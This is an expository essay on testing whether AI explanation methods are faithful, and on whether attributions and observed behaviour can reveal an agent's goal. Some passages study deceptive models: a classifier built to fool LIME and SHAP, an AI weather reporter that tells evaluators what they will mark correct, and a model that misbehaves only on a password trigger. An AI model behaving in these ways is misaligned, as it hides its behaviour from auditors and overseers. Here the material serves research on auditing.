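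But as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR tests a series of retrained models rather than the one the auditor wants to explain, so it is better at measuring which features matter in the dataset than which matter to that model. Redundancy makes this worse because, as Hooker and colleagues note, if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them have been removed.

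CoinRun would be an extreme case. If an agent seeks the coin and an explanation correctly highlights it, ROAR could still give that explanation a bad score, because a new agent trained with the coin erased from every frame could learn to run to the end of the level and collect just as much reward.

The test also seems to favour blurry maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards them, and in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation*, smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its results close to those of the best methods.

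### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic test. If an explanation depends on what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and compared the saliency maps at each stage with the original.

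Randomizing the network's weights substantially changed the maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

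The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they had randomised many layers, the outline of a bird was still visible and the ranking of pixels by magnitude was still similar. When they included the pixels' signs in the comparison, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they began randomising. The method multiplies an average gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, so the input's shape tends to appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

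In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 per cent. These networks had memorised the images without learning any real connection between image and label. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

A method can pass these tests without explaining the network's decisions. One that scrambled the network's weights and printed them as a heat map would pass, since its output would change with the weights. Failing the tests may not prove that a method is unfaithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed and highlighted the right object. The earlier failures therefore depended partly on the images and the task.

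### Planting a known dependence

Faithfulness can also be measured by comparing an explanation with a known correct answer, which none of the tests described so far does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such answers by training models to rely on a spurious signal, one with no real connection to the task. For example, they put a hospital tag on the images of children before puberty in a set of hand X-rays sorted by age group. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

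They confirmed each dependence by adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched to the class with the signal, they counted the model as dependent. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10 per cent.

When a model depends on the tag, the ideal saliency map for a tagged image highlights only the tag. The table gives the average similarity between this ideal map and the actual maps for the X-rays. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

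| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row suggests that attribution can help confirm a visible dependence the auditor already suspects. The second row shows false alarms, since the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. Guided backpropagation has the best result in the first row despite failing the randomisation tests, perhaps because a printed tag has many sharp edges. With the blurred background, no method was reliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

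An auditor who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. For these images, the maps from dependent and normal models had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, so the maps differed. But a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag, and an auditor usually doesn't have a normal model to compare against.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some knew that it might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, no explanation, or the results of TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts that the user names in advance.

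People who did not get the warning gave a model that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 3 when they saw any of the explanations and 4 when they saw none. The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. With the warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for SmoothGrad.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may effectively detect unknown spurious signals. It scores all explanation types on a common scale, which the 2022 experiments did not. Even so, the user study had a discouraging result, and it is the closest of these tests to an auditor's real situation.

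### Classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP

An auditor may also face a developer who wants to hide something. In 2020, Slack and four colleagues published an attack that works because many of the altered copies LIME and SHAP rely on look unrealistic.

The attacker builds a classifier that checks whether an input looks like a real record or an altered copy, then discriminates only if it looks real. In a demonstration on COMPAS, a dataset about defendants and their risk of reoffending, the classifier used only race to judge real defendants, but the explanations did not show race as important.

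A faithfulness test that used similar altered copies would also miss the trick. It could give the explanation an excellent score, because the explanation correctly describes how the classifier treats those copies. Checking the classifier's decisions on real defendants of different races would be a better way to catch the trick, and it requires no explanation.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, reach a similar conclusion about any case where the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. A bank that wants to protect a loan refusal from challenge can choose whichever method and settings give the most convenient explanation, without rigging its model. They argue that an examiner can at best test whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, and would usually do better to test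 the decisions directly. They are more positive about uses such as debugging, where everyone wants the same thing.

### Recent tests on language models

Deletion curves remain a standard way to score new methods. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) used two such measures to evaluate a method that traces influence through a model's intermediate reasoning. The method scored better than its rivals in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. This is evidence that it ranks parts of the input more accurately, although the usual doubt about unfamiliar inputs still applies.

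*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of generated text by removing the source sentences that an explanation identifies, having the model write its answer again, and checking whether the new text still supports the original statement. But the model can often supply the same fact from memory, so the new text may still support the statement even if the model used the source sentences the first time.

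Basu and Chakraborty compared their randomised test with conventional scores in 120 set-ups, using the written reasoning of ten recent models. The two approaches gave different results for comprehensiveness in 53 set-ups, and in 49 of those only the conventional score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a sentiment task, removing almost anything damaged the output, so the explanation had a high comprehensiveness score of 0.86 but beat only 20 per cent of random selections.

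Other researchers have tested the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) defines a measure's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, and uses random attributions as the unfaithful ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) extends the idea to language models' written explanations, where random text would be too easy to reject.

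Researchers edited a model's knowledge to create two versions that would give the same answer for different reasons. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because it has Berlin as the capital and the other because it has London. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure of faithfulness should distinguish these two cases, and guessing would succeed half the time.

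None of the seven measures beat guessing on all four tasks for both models. One measure replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks how much the answer changes. On fact-checking, it identified the faithful explanation 82 per cent of the time for a Qwen model and 28 per cent for a Gemma model. The most reliable measure, which rewords the reasoning, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight combinations of model and task.

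Some of the failures may have come from the editing, which worked poorly on one task. Yes-or-no measures were also at a disadvantage because a tie counted as a failure. But the results varied greatly between models even on fact-checking, where the editing worked well. An auditor can't assume that a measure validated on one language model will work on another.

### From one output to an objective

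Even a perfect score on all these tests would not show what the CoinRun agent's objective is. Every formula above compares the output for a particular input, x, with the output for altered versions of x. Averaging the scores over thousands of ordinary frames would measure how well each explanation fits its own output, on average, in levels where the coin is at the far right. The average would not depend on where the agent would go if the coin were somewhere else.

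The experiments with planted signals tested behaviour in new situations by adding the tag to new images. Like moving the coin in CoinRun, this tested the model directly rather than the explanations.

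## What can explanations at single inputs prove about a complex model?

People who ask for an explanation often want to predict how a model would respond to a different input. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer wants to know whether a classifier would still work without the hospital tag. Since 2022, researchers have proved several theorems that limit what anyone can conclude from an attribution about such questions. The basic difficulty arises even in a model with one input.

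### Two functions with the same attribution

Consider the models

f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x²

at the input x = 1, with a baseline of 0. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since x is the only feature, completeness requires a method to give it the whole difference, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients both attribute 1 to x in both models. But a small increase in x raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. The slope of g is 3 − 4x, so g climbs to a peak of 1.125 at x = 0.75 and is already falling when it reaches the input, where its slope is −1.

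If x is an applicant's income and the output is a credit score, the attribution of 1 is correct under both models, because this applicant scores 1 more than someone with no income. An applicant who responded to the attribution by earning more would raise their score under f but lower it under g.

Both functions belong to the family x + c·x(1 − x), where c = 0 gives f and c = 2 gives g. The added term is zero at the baseline and at the input, so the attribution is 1 for every value of c, while the slope at the input is 1 − c. An auditor who thinks c is as likely to be above 1 as below it learns nothing from the attribution about which way the output will move. Without the leading x, the model is c·x(1 − x) and the attribution is zero however steep the slope is, so a zero attribution doesn't show that a model ignores a feature.

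### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the same thing can happen with any complete and linear attribution method. They treat the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor wants to know whether a model has some behaviour, such as a score that rises with income, and uses a rule, possibly with some randomness, to turn the attributions into a yes or no.

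The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the model has the behaviour. Its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the model lacks it. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that the auditor can't rule out in advance. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. According to the theorem, every rule based on complete and linear attributions satisfies

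sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

so none can guarantee an improvement on guessing. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem needs two assumptions. Roughly, the first is that the behaviour in question depends on what the model does within a limited neighbourhood of the input, while the baseline includes inputs outside it. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough that fixing a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood leaves it free to vary outside. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption, but straight lines don't, because a line's slope in one place determines its slope everywhere.

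The proof constructs two models that no rule can tell apart:

1. Take a model A that has the behaviour near the input and a model B that lacks it, each a sum of one-feature functions.
2. For such models, completeness and linearity fix the attribution to feature i as fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the baseline.
3. Leave B unchanged near the input, but raise or lower it further away until its attributions equal A's.
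4. Any rule must now answer yes with the same probability, p, for both models.
5. The rule's sensitivity is therefore at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, and these add up to 1.

This rules out a guarantee, but attributions may still support correct conclusions about many models. An auditor who already knew that the credit score never falls as income rises could exclude g. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result, so the problem isn't limited to the worst case.

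### How far do gradients reach?

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the gradient does distinguish f from g. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes, but it is hard to know how small a change must be. If an auditor extended the slope of g at x = 1 in a straight line, they would predict an output of 1.75 at x = 0.25, where the true output is 0.625.

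*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* analyses eight popular methods, including LIME, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP. All eight approximate the model with a simpler function, and they differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they measure the approximation's error. No method is best for every neighbourhood, so an auditor has to decide how large a change to the input matters before choosing one, which is hard if the request is only to "explain this output".

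Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on trained networks, using tabular data and images. On simple tabular data, plain local methods such as the gradient did better than complete and linear ones. On images, every method performed close to chance. The theorem doesn't cover gradients, so their poor performance on images is a separate empirical finding.

When two features carry nearly the same information, two networks trained on the same data can be equally accurate even though each relies mainly on a different one of the two. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can then be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. To be faithful to both networks, a ranking must reverse the order of the two features from one network to the other, but a stable ranking must keep the order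 the same. An auditor concerned with one particular network can give up stability across retraining, but a general conclusion about models trained on these data requires it.

### When is an explanation informative?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns particular questions about a model, while Günther and colleagues consider whether an auditor can learn anything substantial from an explanation, whatever the question.

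One way to test whether an explanation is informative is to start with all the functions the model could be, given what the auditor already knows. Seeing the model's output at one input rules out the functions that produce a different output there. Seeing the explanation as well rules out those that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set of functions is strictly less complex than the set left after seeing the output alone.

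They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which is a set of functions' ability to fit random noise. To calculate it, draw n random inputs and flip a coin for each one, labelling it +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match these meaningless labels, and average the result over many repetitions:

R = average of [the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) for any g in the set]

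where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. A set containing one function scores 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out over many repetitions. A set containing every function with outputs between −1 and 1 scores 1, because one of them will fit any labels perfectly. If an explanation lowers the score, it has restricted what the model could be doing at other inputs.

By this standard, an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but useless, because it rules out no functions. An explanation can also rule out some functions and still be uninformative. A decision tree compares features with thresholds, and its output is constant between them, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero rules out only trees with a threshold exactly at the input, and the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before.

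SHAP is informative about the coin-and-path model, which has only four possible frames. An auditor who sees the score of 3 and the Shapley values of 2.5 and 0.5, measured from the empty frame, can work out that the empty frame scores 0 and that a coin behind an obstacle scores 2 more than a clear path with no coin. This rules out most combinations of those last two scores, but they could still be 2 and 0, or 5 and 3, or any other pair with the same difference.

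The situation is different if the features vary continuously and the model can be arbitrarily complex. An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for hypothetical people who share at least one exact value with her, such as her income to the last penny. A deep enough tree can treat any finite sample of other people in any way without changing those outputs or the average, so her SHAP values stay the same. Günther and colleagues therefore prove that SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth.

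The same is true of sums of one-feature functions built from such trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for these sums. The auditor would know exactly how much the applicant's income contributed, but not how much an income one penny higher would contribute. The proof assumes continuous data, so SHAP values can reveal more in real records, where many people share an age or a job title.

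SHAP can also fail on a simple model if the data leave part of the input space empty. In the earlier example, where half of all frames had a coin and a clear path and half had neither, the interventional version of SHAP attributed 1.25 to the coin and 0.25 to the path. A second model swaps the scores for the two frames that never occur, giving 0 to a coin behind an obstacle and 2 to a clear path with no coin. Its attributions are 0.25 for the coin and 1.25 for the path. Both models give the same score to every frame that does occur, so their attributions differ only because of frames the agent will never see.

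### What would make explanations informative?

Günther and colleagues also study anchors and counterfactual explanations, which aren't attributions. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above £30,000 and debt below £5,000", together with the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision, such as the same application with £10,000 more income. The table shows their main results.

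| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for | Added information that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limited slope and curvature | A guarantee that the gradient changes slowly nearby |
| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of limited depth | None studied |
| Anchor | Trees of unlimited depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees of limited depth | A guarantee that the rule has no exceptions |
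| Counterfactual | Trees of unlimited depth and all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth | A guarantee that no closer input changes the decision |

A model has to be simple in a particular way for its gradients to be informative. Gradients determine a straight line completely, but they are uninformative about functions that only have to stay within a tiny distance of a straight line, because a ripple too small to matter can have any slope.

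The function g shows how a guarantee can help. Suppose the auditor knows that its slope at x = 1 is −1 and changes by at most 4 per unit of x. The slope can't reach zero until x moves by at least 1/4, so the auditor can be certain that the output falls steadily between 0.75 and 1.25. This is the best possible guarantee for g, which turns at 0.75. Günther and colleagues call an explanation with such a guarantee locally stable, and prove that locally stable gradients are informative whenever the model's slope is also bounded.

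But the auditor can't get this guarantee from the gradient itself. It has to come from analysing the network or constraining its training. Günther and colleagues cite evidence that image classifiers can be accurate and still have low curvature, so some useful models may qualify.

Counterfactual explanations have the same limitation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that, for continuous functions, they are uninformative without stability, even if the provider promises that going further in the same direction won't reverse the new decision. Suppose a bank promises an applicant that it would approve her loan if she earned at least £10,000 more. The promise applies only to people who match her in every other respect, and they are a vanishingly small share of possible applicants. She would still find the promise very useful. "Informative"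 here describes what an explanation reveals about randomly chosen other inputs, which matters more to an auditor than to her.

The definition is also all-or-nothing. Gradients count as informative under any fixed limit on curvature, even one so loose that the auditor would learn almost nothing from them. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that practical conclusions require a measure of how much information an explanation carries.

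Even so, they find it hard to imagine current local methods being suitable for auditing, regulation or high-risk uses, including under the European Union's AI Act. Their negative results also apply to developers debugging their own models, a use Bordt and colleagues had viewed more positively. Their conclusion seems too strong as a verdict on every model, because a trained network is a particular function and may be much smoother than the worst member of its class. But it is reasonable to require a developer who offers a gradient or a SHAP value as grounds for a prediction to show that the model is simple enough, or the explanation stable enough, to support it.

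### Can an inaccurate explanation still be useful?

Results from experiments with doctors are more favourable. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which radiologists worked with an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. The human-AI teams were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the black-box system alone. Experts with explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

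This result is compatible with the theorems, because a radiologist can judge whether a highlighted patch contains a lesion without inferring how the model would treat a different X-ray. Another study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, from 2021, is closer to the theorems' subject. Its explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change when the input changed, which is possible if that particular model is well behaved in the range the users consider. The theorems rule out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, and the study didn't test for one.

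The evidence on human performance is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues also describe studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept the system's output uncritically, or made the human-AI team less accurate. They argue that developers can reduce this risk, for example by having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the system's recommendation. They don't consider post-hoc explanation a complete solution, and recommend combining it with information about a system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses.

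The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, making the original unnecessary. Any useful post-hoc explanation must therefore be partly wrong, and some critics conclude that it can only be a rationalisation.

Philosophers who defend these methods reply that science relies on models that are partly wrong. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules have no volume and never attract one another, but it still helps students understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Similarly, LIME treats a network as linear and sets minor influences to zero, which can make an important pattern easier to see. Hatherley and colleagues make a similar point by quoting the philosopher Andrés Páez, who notes that models and idealisations contribute to scientific understanding despite being literally false.

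This is a good answer to the claim that any inaccuracy makes an explanation useless. But physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, and they have more accurate equations for those conditions. LIME's user has a linear model and a score for how well it fits the altered copies, but usually doesn't know how far the fit extends for this particular network. A locally stable explanation would supply some of that knowledge, since it comes with a radius within which it holds. Defenders of idealised explanations and Günther and colleagues reach different conclusions, but both need to know the range over which the simplification works.

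### Querying the model directly

An auditor who knows which change to the input matters can often make that change and look at the output. For g, the outputs at x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 are 1.08 and 0.88, compared with 0.9 and 1.1 for f. These two queries show which model gives a higher score to someone with a slightly higher income, which no complete attribution measured from zero could do. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is clearly defined, repeatedly evaluating the model can outperform many complex attribution methods.

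A simple calculation shows why random queries work. Suppose an auditor wants to check that a model gives the same decision throughout some neighbourhood. If a share q of the inputs there are exceptions, the chance that m independent random queries miss all of them is

(1 − q)ᵐ

If one input in 1,000 is an exception, 3,000 queries have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of features or the model's complexity, so it still holds for the rich model classes behind the impossibility theorems.

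Several thousand queries may take a lot of computation on a large model, but LIME and sampling versions of SHAP also need many queries, and they compress the results into one number per feature. An auditor with a specific question could use the same number of queries to test it and keep the individual results.

Checking explanations can be harder than checking decisions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study how an auditor or a group of users could check an untrusted provider by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for inconsistencies. They prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this requires, and the number can be extremely large when inputs have many features. Because each explanation applies only near its own input, two randomly chosen inputs are rarely close enough for one explanation to be checked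 against the other.

Direct queries also have limits. Random sampling can show that exceptions are rare but not that there are none, so it would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when a particular password appears. The auditor also has to choose the neighbourhood and decide which changes are realistic. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a single frame and rerunning the policy would show whether the coin's position affects the next move. Repeating this over many frames would show reliably how the agent responds to the coin, though inferring a goal from even a complete record of behaviour is a separate problem.

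## When do different objectives produce the same decisions and explanations?

An auditor with perfectly faithful explanations and a complete record of an agent's behavior in its training environment may still not know the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can behave identically there. A short proof shows this for local explanations.

### Same outputs, same explanation

Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies of two agents, and let N(x) be the set of inputs that a method uses to explain the output at x. For occlusion, LIME and SHAP, N(x) contains x and its altered copies. For the plain gradient, it is a tiny neighbourhood around x, and for Integrated Gradients it is a narrow tube around the line from the baseline to x. These methods calculate an explanation E from the outputs on N(x) and nothing else. Therefore

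if π₁(z) = π₂(z) for every z in N(x), then E(π₁, x) = E(π₂, x)

whatever the agents do elsewhere. If the method samples its copies at random, the two explanations may differ by chance, but neither agent is more likely than the other to produce a given explanation. An auditor who thought the two goals equally likely beforehand should still think so afterwards. Explaining thousands of frames doesn't help if the policies agree on every altered copy of every frame.

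Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, also depend on the network's internal structure, so they can produce different saliency maps for networks with identical outputs. But networks with the same goal can differ in structure, so different maps are not in themselves evidence of different goals.

The same problem can arise with a model that answers questions. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI weather reporter whose developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind but have no measurements of sunshine. One possible agent reports its own best guess, and another gives whatever answer its evaluators would mark as correct. Both get full marks on every question the developers can check. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy that uses only feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the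 honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. If the two agents also respond alike to altered weather reports, an attribution for their answers to "What is the temperature?" will give the thermometer reading the same credit in both.

The derivation requires the agents to respond in the same way to the altered copies as well as the original frames. Two agents can make the same move in every ordinary frame but respond differently to a copy without the coin. Local explanations can distinguish the agents' goals only in cases like this.

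### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some reward functions produce the same behaviour even in situations that the auditor has never seen. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the best-known family. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state s of the environment. When an action a takes the agent from s to s′, change the reward to

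R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over a long trajectory, the potential added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every trajectory from that state gains or loses the same amount, so the best one is still the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the best policy unless something more is known about the environment.

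In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal on the right. If every step to the right earns an extra 3 points, the cyclist can gain points forever by going back and forth, since each step right gains 2 and each step left loses only 1. A potential that rises by 3 with each position to the right also takes away 3 points for every step left, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally. The same problem occurred in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for approaching its goal but not penalised for moving away rode in circles around its starting point.

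Shaping leaves the best policy and explanations of it unchanged, but it can completely change explanations of the critic. If V(s) is the best expected future reward from state s, shaping turns it into V(s) − Φ(s). Setting Φ equal to V makes the new value zero in every state, so a saliency map of an accurate critic would be blank. If Φ is instead minus the number of clouds in the frame, each cloud raises the critic's value by 1, and a faithful map will highlight the clouds even though they affect no decision.

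Behaviour in a single known environment constrains the reward function even less. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an agent that chooses better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones. With n states and k actions, its reward function contains nk numbers, but its policy provides only n(k − 1) constraints because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. With 100 states and 4 actions, this leaves 100 of the 400 rewards free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy of this kind, and any choice of value for each state, exactly one reward function produces both. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous states and actions, and notes that rewards for events the agent never encounters can also vary freely. In the original CoinRun levels, a coin in the middle of the level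 was such an event.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that if two reward functions produce the same object, such as a policy, anything calculated from that object is also the same for both. An explanation calculated from a policy's outputs therefore cannot distinguish between reward functions that produce the same policy.

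This ambiguity is harmless if the auditor only wants to know what the agent will do in the same environment, because all the remaining reward functions predict the same behavior. It matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues show that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, and the action leads somewhere different after deployment, the training evidence may be compatible with any expected reward for that action.

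### Goals, beliefs and competence

These results assume that the agent pursues its goal competently. If the auditor doesn't know how competent the agent is, the ambiguity is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy. They prove that any reward function can fit any policy, given a suitable planner. An agent that runs skilfully to the coin might be maximising a reward for coins, or it might equally be trying to avoid coins with a planner that always chooses the worst available action. In symbols, (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same behaviour in every environment, so observing the agent in more environments can't distinguish them.

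Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't identify its objective. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to a computer program. Some absurd pairs are even simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that looks only one step ahead and a reward of 1 for doing whatever the agent does. The argument is partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or planner, which behaviour alone can't supply.

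This is less of a concern for an auditor who only wants predictions, because (p, R) and (−p, −R) give the same predictions. It becomes a practical problem when an agent's competence might change. An agent that runs past a displaced coin might not be seeking coins, or it might be seeking them but fail to recognise one in an unfamiliar place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) mentions this second possibility. Better vision would help the agent get the coin only in the second case.

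Uncertainty about an AI's beliefs causes a similar problem, even when its goal is known. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise an outcome score. Two possible models of how treatment, blood pressure and outcome are related both fit everything observed so far, but they imply different choices for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has changed. Under one model, the two treatments have expected scores of 0.2 and 0.8, so the AI should choose the second treatment. Under the other, the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, so it should choose the first. The paper also derives conditions under which past behaviour rules out some decisions in a new environment, but in this example it rules out neither treatment.

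### Changing the environment

An auditor can learn much more about a competent agent's goals by changing its environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity concerns only the units of reward, such as dollars or cents, and does not affect behaviour in any environment. Experimental ambiguity arises when the auditor has not yet observed the agent in a situation where two goals call for different actions.

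An agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x illustrates experimental ambiguity. It might value only x, or it might also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls can show that the agent does value y. Another layout shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

An experimenter with complete control over the environment could measure every reward in this way:

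1. Let the agent choose between staying in one state and moving to another, for many pairs of states at once. Each round eliminates half of the candidates for the most valuable state.
2. Find the least valuable state in the same way.
3. For every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent, which shows where that state lies between the two.

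The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, and about 20 would be enough to measure 100 states to within 1 per cent of the range. By comparison, Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10 × 10 mazes whose most valuable square was worth 10 points. Even the best method that used a single maze was off by an average of more than 5 points on the square it estimated least accurately.

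Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent that sometimes takes worse actions in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify its reward, up to an added constant. But the choice of environments matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two small mazes with the same reward features but different layouts. A reward learned in one maze works in both, but a reward learned in the other can fail when the layout changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides algorithms for choosing which environments to observe, with guarantees on how many demonstrations they need.

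All of this assumes that the agent pursues the same reward in every environment, which is doubtful for a neural network in unfamiliar surroundings. The principle still applies to local explanations, because altering a frame is like putting the agent in a new environment for one decision. The alteration helps distinguish between possible goals only if they call for different decisions there.

### What does the ghost matter for?

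An explanation can correctly identify the most important object in a frame without showing what the agent is trying to do with it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pacman with different reward functions. A "hunter" got 1 point for each energy pill or ghost it ate. Ms. Pacman can eat ghosts only while they are blue, after she has eaten an energy pill. Otherwise they kill her. A "survivor" got half a point for each time step it stayed alive, and a "death-seeker" lost half a point for each, so it did best by dying quickly. A fourth agent collected dots.

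Suppose Ms. Pacman is in a corridor and can go left or right. With no ghost nearby, each agent chooses each direction with probability 0.5. The table shows what might happen when a ghost appears on the right. The attribution is the increase in the probability of the agent's preferred move.

| Agent | Move with an ordinary ghost | Attribution to the ghost | Move with a blue ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
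| Hunter | Left, 0.9 | 0.4 | Right, 0.9 |
| Survivor | Left, 0.9 | 0.4 | Either, 0.5 |
| Death-seeker | Right, 0.9 | 0.4 | Either, 0.5 |

Suppose three Pac-Man agents each meet an ordinary ghost. One aims to survive, one to eat ghosts, and one to die. A saliency map would highlight the ghost equally for all three. The agent that wants to die would move towards the ghost, so an auditor could identify it without an explanation. The hunter and the survivor would both flee, because a hunter that dies can't eat any more ghosts, and their maps would also be the same. Their moves would differ if the ghost were blue, because the hunter could then eat it and would chase it.

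Different goals can share subgoals, such as staying alive. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. There were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that valued only chests and an agent that valued keys for their own sake would both have gone after every key. An attribution method would have given the nearest key a high score for either agent. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

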